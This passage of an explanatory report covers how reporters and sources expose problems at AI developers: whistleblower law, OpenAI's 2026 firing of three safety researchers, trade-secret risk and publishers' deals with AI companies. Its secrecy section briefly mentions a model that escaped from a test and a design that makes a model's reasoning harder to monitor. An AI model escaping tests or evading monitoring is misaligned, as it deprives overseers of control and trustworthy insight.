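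The nearest equivalent to the Rogers Commission would be a commission that Congress established by law with subpoena power, as it did in 2002 to investigate the September 11 attacks. It could ask OpenAI's executives what they knew in May 2026 and what they did about it, questions that METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. The Rogers Commission asked Thiokol's executives similar questions 17 days after the launch.

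## Legal and commercial limits on sources and newsrooms

Unless an official body demands an AI developer's records, reporters depend on its employees to learn what happened inside the company. Those employees can lose their jobs and much of their pay for talking, and American law gives them almost no protection if they take a safety warning to a newspaper. Newspapers have far more freedom to publish, but many now sell their articles to AI developers, and a few are suing these companies.

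### What an employee risks

Dismissal is the quickest penalty. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can fire them without giving a reason unless a particular law forbids the reason. It is also expensive for AI staff, because developers pay them partly in shares that they earn over several years. Someone due $4 million in equal parts over four years would lose $2 million if the company fired them after two. The exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024 had put even the shares people had already earned at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign one, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

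A company can also sue. New employees normally agree in writing to keep its information confidential. If they break this agreement, the company can claim damages and ask a judge to forbid further disclosures. Trade-secret theft is harder to prove, because the company must show that the information is valuable partly because others don't know it, and that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights plainly qualify. A report on failed tests might too, since a rival could learn from it which methods don't work. An email in which an executive dismisses a warning is much less likely to qualify.

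Stealing a trade secret can be a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that the leaker meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which would be difficult if the leaker gave the document to a newspaper for free. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't cover disclosures to reporters.

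Reporters face much less legal risk than their sources. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had played no part in recording it and the subject was of public concern. A California appeals court ruled in O'Grady v. Superior Court (2006) that Apple could not force news websites to reveal who had leaked them details of an unreleased product.

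A reporter can expose a source by accident. In 2017 The Intercept showed officials a copy of a leaked National Security Agency report to check that it was genuine. Investigators noticed creases suggesting that it had been printed, and found that six people had printed the report. One of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the outlet. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. A private company can't get a search warrant, but it can check its own access logs, so a reporter verifying a document with an AI developer would do better to describe it than to send the file.

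### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. There is no public evidence that any of the three gave a reporter anything, but the case concerned contact with outsiders, so it matters to anyone thinking of giving information to a reporter.

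OpenAI told the Journal that the three safety researchers it had fired had mishandled sensitive information by not following its procedures. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information it said the researchers had mishandled.

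The researchers gave their side in social media posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the attack | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
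| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | Senior people knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported the mistake within minutes |

Three weeks later the Journal added that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

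OpenAI has a reasonable complaint if staff discussed its secrets in disappearing messages, since it cannot check what they shared. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could interest an attacker. But many careful people use disappearing messages out of habit, and the researchers deny sharing anything outside the mandates of their jobs. OpenAI could settle much of this dispute by describing the kind of information involved without disclosing it.

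Critics of the dismissals have focused on their timing. Koch and two other supporters of whistleblowers pointed out in an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that Sam Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September. On 29 September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed developers to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later. This looks bad, but a company can welcome evaluators without letting each employee decide what to send them. Koch also assumes that the contact with evaluators was the real reason for the dismissals, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

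Whoever is right, the firings probably discouraged other employees. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former coworkers were now afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The phone checks matter especially to reporters, who often ask sources to use Signal with disappearing messages. An employee who does so may now expect the employer to treat it as suspicious.

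Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, and set a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. Their letter, like Hawley's to Meta, could not compel an answer.

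An earlier dismissal shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to its planned sexually explicit chatbot. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. A reporter can print both accounts, but only the company's personnel records and the people involved could show which is true.

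### Which warnings the law protects

After the October dismissals, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that California's existing law generally protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company. It doesn't protect those who go to the press or to private safety groups. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as adding that disclosures to such groups probably shouldn't have legal protection.

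| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover telling the press? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes, under certain conditions | Generally no |
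| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | A bill, also offered as an amendment to the annual defense bill | No | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |

SB 53 protects only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which requires identifying something illegal. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards.

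The danger must also meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, unless the employee is reporting a violation of SB 53 itself. A threat to seven lives, like the one Roger Boisjoly described in 1985, would fall far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. That threat might have qualified only on financial damage, because the shuttle was so expensive.

European law comes closest to protecting a newspaper's source. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects employees who go public after reporting to the authorities and getting no adequate response in time. They can also go public directly if they reasonably believe that a breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or no action. In either case, they must have reason to believe that someone broke the rules. The AI Act may make this easier to show, because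 it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk could itself be a breach. But the main American developers employ most of their researchers outside the EU, and those researchers would usually have to rely on their own country's law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who warn regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, use the Hugging Face attack to show why the bill would help. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack and told a government body, because the danger might not have involved a violation. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. That would indirectly help reporters,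 who cannot read arbitration files the way they can court files.

In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the defense bill, and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has a whistleblower section. All of these were still proposals in August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

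Even if Grassley's bill passes, an American employee who wants the public to know about a danger will have to tell an official and hope the official publishes it. Allan McDonald's story reached the public in much this order in 1986, but the Rogers Commission was already investigating the disaster, and he told it before he told the Times.

### Whether employees trust the channels

There is little good survey evidence on whether AI employees know about or trust their reporting channels. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about a report, but the channel can only help employees who know about it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers it graded to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

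Open letters give some idea of what employees think. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of the AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Many staff therefore seem willing to take a public position when they can do it together, which is much safer than sending a document to a reporter alone. But people who sign letters are not a random sample, and neither letter shows how many employees reported a concern internally and were satisfied with the answer.

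### When secrecy is justified

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. A leak could help thieves and hostile states, or let a rival copy a method that took years to develop. It could also damage an effort to make AI safer. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. Korbak and colleagues, who deny having leaked it, wrote that it undermined their attempt to get several companies to limit designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. They didn't explain how, but a company that learns a rival is benefiting from such a design has more reason to adopt it.

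A reporter can usually separate the safety finding from the details that make it dangerous.

| Subject | What the public needs to know | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the company's network | How long it existed and who had received a warning | How to exploit it, at least until the company repairs it |
| A model that escaped from a test | How often it did so, what it reached and how staff responded | Working attack code and login details |
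| A model that can help make a biological weapon | What level of help it gave and whether managers knew before release | The questions and answers |
| A design that makes a model harder to monitor | How much worse monitoring became and who approved the design | How to build it |

The last case is the hardest, because a competent rival may learn where to look just from a report that a method exists. A reporter could ask an independent expert to read the sensitive passages in confidence and give the company time to point out specific dangers. The newspaper should tell readers what kind of detail it left out and why.

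The Times has handled similar requests from the government in different ways. It held back a report on the National Security Agency's warrantless eavesdropping for about a year, until December 2005, by which time a presidential election had passed. Its executive editor, Bill Keller, said that further reporting had satisfied the editors that they could publish without exposing secret methods. In 2013 the Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported that the agency could defeat much of the encryption used online, although intelligence officials had asked them not to. The news organizations removed some specific facts and published the rest, arguing that the public debate was valuable. An AI company's request for a few weeks to repair a flaw is much more reasonable than a request to hold the whole story indefinitely.

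### Deals and lawsuits between publishers and AI developers

Several outlets that exposed problems at AI developers had financial ties to them, because the companies pay publishers to use their articles to train models or answer questions.

| Outlet | Financial tie | Critical reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement since December 2023; agreed in May 2025 to license articles to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic | OpenAI's ignored security warnings |
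| The Wall Street Journal | Its owner, News Corp, signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024 | OpenAI's dropped model and its dismissals; Google's undisclosed break-ins |
| Vox | Its owner signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024 | OpenAI's exit papers, 12 days before the deal |
| Axios | Agreed in January 2025 to take OpenAI's money for local newsrooms | Tens of thousands of security incidents; employees' fears |
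| Reuters | Agreed in October 2024 to let Meta's chatbot use its news | Meta's chatbot rules |

These cases show that critical reporting is still possible under a deal. For the largest publishers, the payments are also small relative to their revenue. The Journal reported that News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, at a company with annual revenue of more than $8 billion. A struggling publisher could depend much more on such a payment.

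A lawsuit might push coverage the other way. The Times has a direct interest in OpenAI's reputation, and the stakes of its suit against OpenAI rose in September 2026, when the Justice Department took the company's side. But OpenAI is not known to have disputed the emails at the center of the newspaper's September article, and the Journal, whose owner OpenAI pays, has published equally damaging stories about the company. If these financial ties strongly influenced reporters at the two newspapers, their coverage should have differed more.

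Editors mostly answer such doubts by disclosing the tie. The Times mentions its suit in articles about OpenAI, and the Journal mentions News Corp's deal. Vox's standard notice adds, "Our reporting remains editorially independent." Some Vox Media staff were uneasy, and their union complained that the company had given them no warning of the deal. Disclosure helps readers judge published articles, but it does not show them when an editor has shortened a story or never assigned it. Researchers could look for this by comparing how coverage changed after publishers signed deals with how it changed over the same period at publishers that did not, as Heese and colleagues did with newspaper closures.

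### Donors, access and technical staff

Foundations pay for some reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms and supports them with donors' money. Some of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A reader could reasonably suspect that this funding leads to more stories about AI's dangers or about Anthropic's rivals. Tarbell says its donors have no influence over what its reporters write.

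One case suggests that a grant does not always soften coverage of the donor. In 2022 the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, awarded a grant to Future Perfect, a section of Vox. That November Kelsey Piper of Future Perfect published messages in which Bankman-Fried cursed regulators, and Vox disclosed the grant and paused the project it was meant to fund. FTX had already collapsed by then, so her article is weak evidence of how the section would have treated him while he was still rich.

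Newsrooms' dependence on companies for news is better documented. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, at Oxford's Reuters Institute, examined 760 articles about AI in British news outlets in 2018 and found that nearly 60 percent were tied to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources worked in the industry, almost twice as many as came from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, and far more investigative reporters now cover AI, but a developer can still choose who receives an early briefing, and it can stop talking to a newsroom. In 2005 Google said it would not speak to the technology site CNET for a year after a CNET reporter published personal details about Google's chief executive that she had found using Google's search engine.

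Reporters with good internal sources depend less on official briefings, but they need technical help to judge what the sources give them. The Times has begun hiring people who can provide it. Dylan Freedman, a machine-learning engineer and journalist, has one of the three bylines on its September article about OpenAI, as republished by The Straits Times. Smaller newsrooms have to rely on experts at universities or evaluation groups, some of whom depend on AI developers for funding or access to models. A newsroom can reduce this problem by consulting several experts with different ties and asking each what evidence would change their mind.
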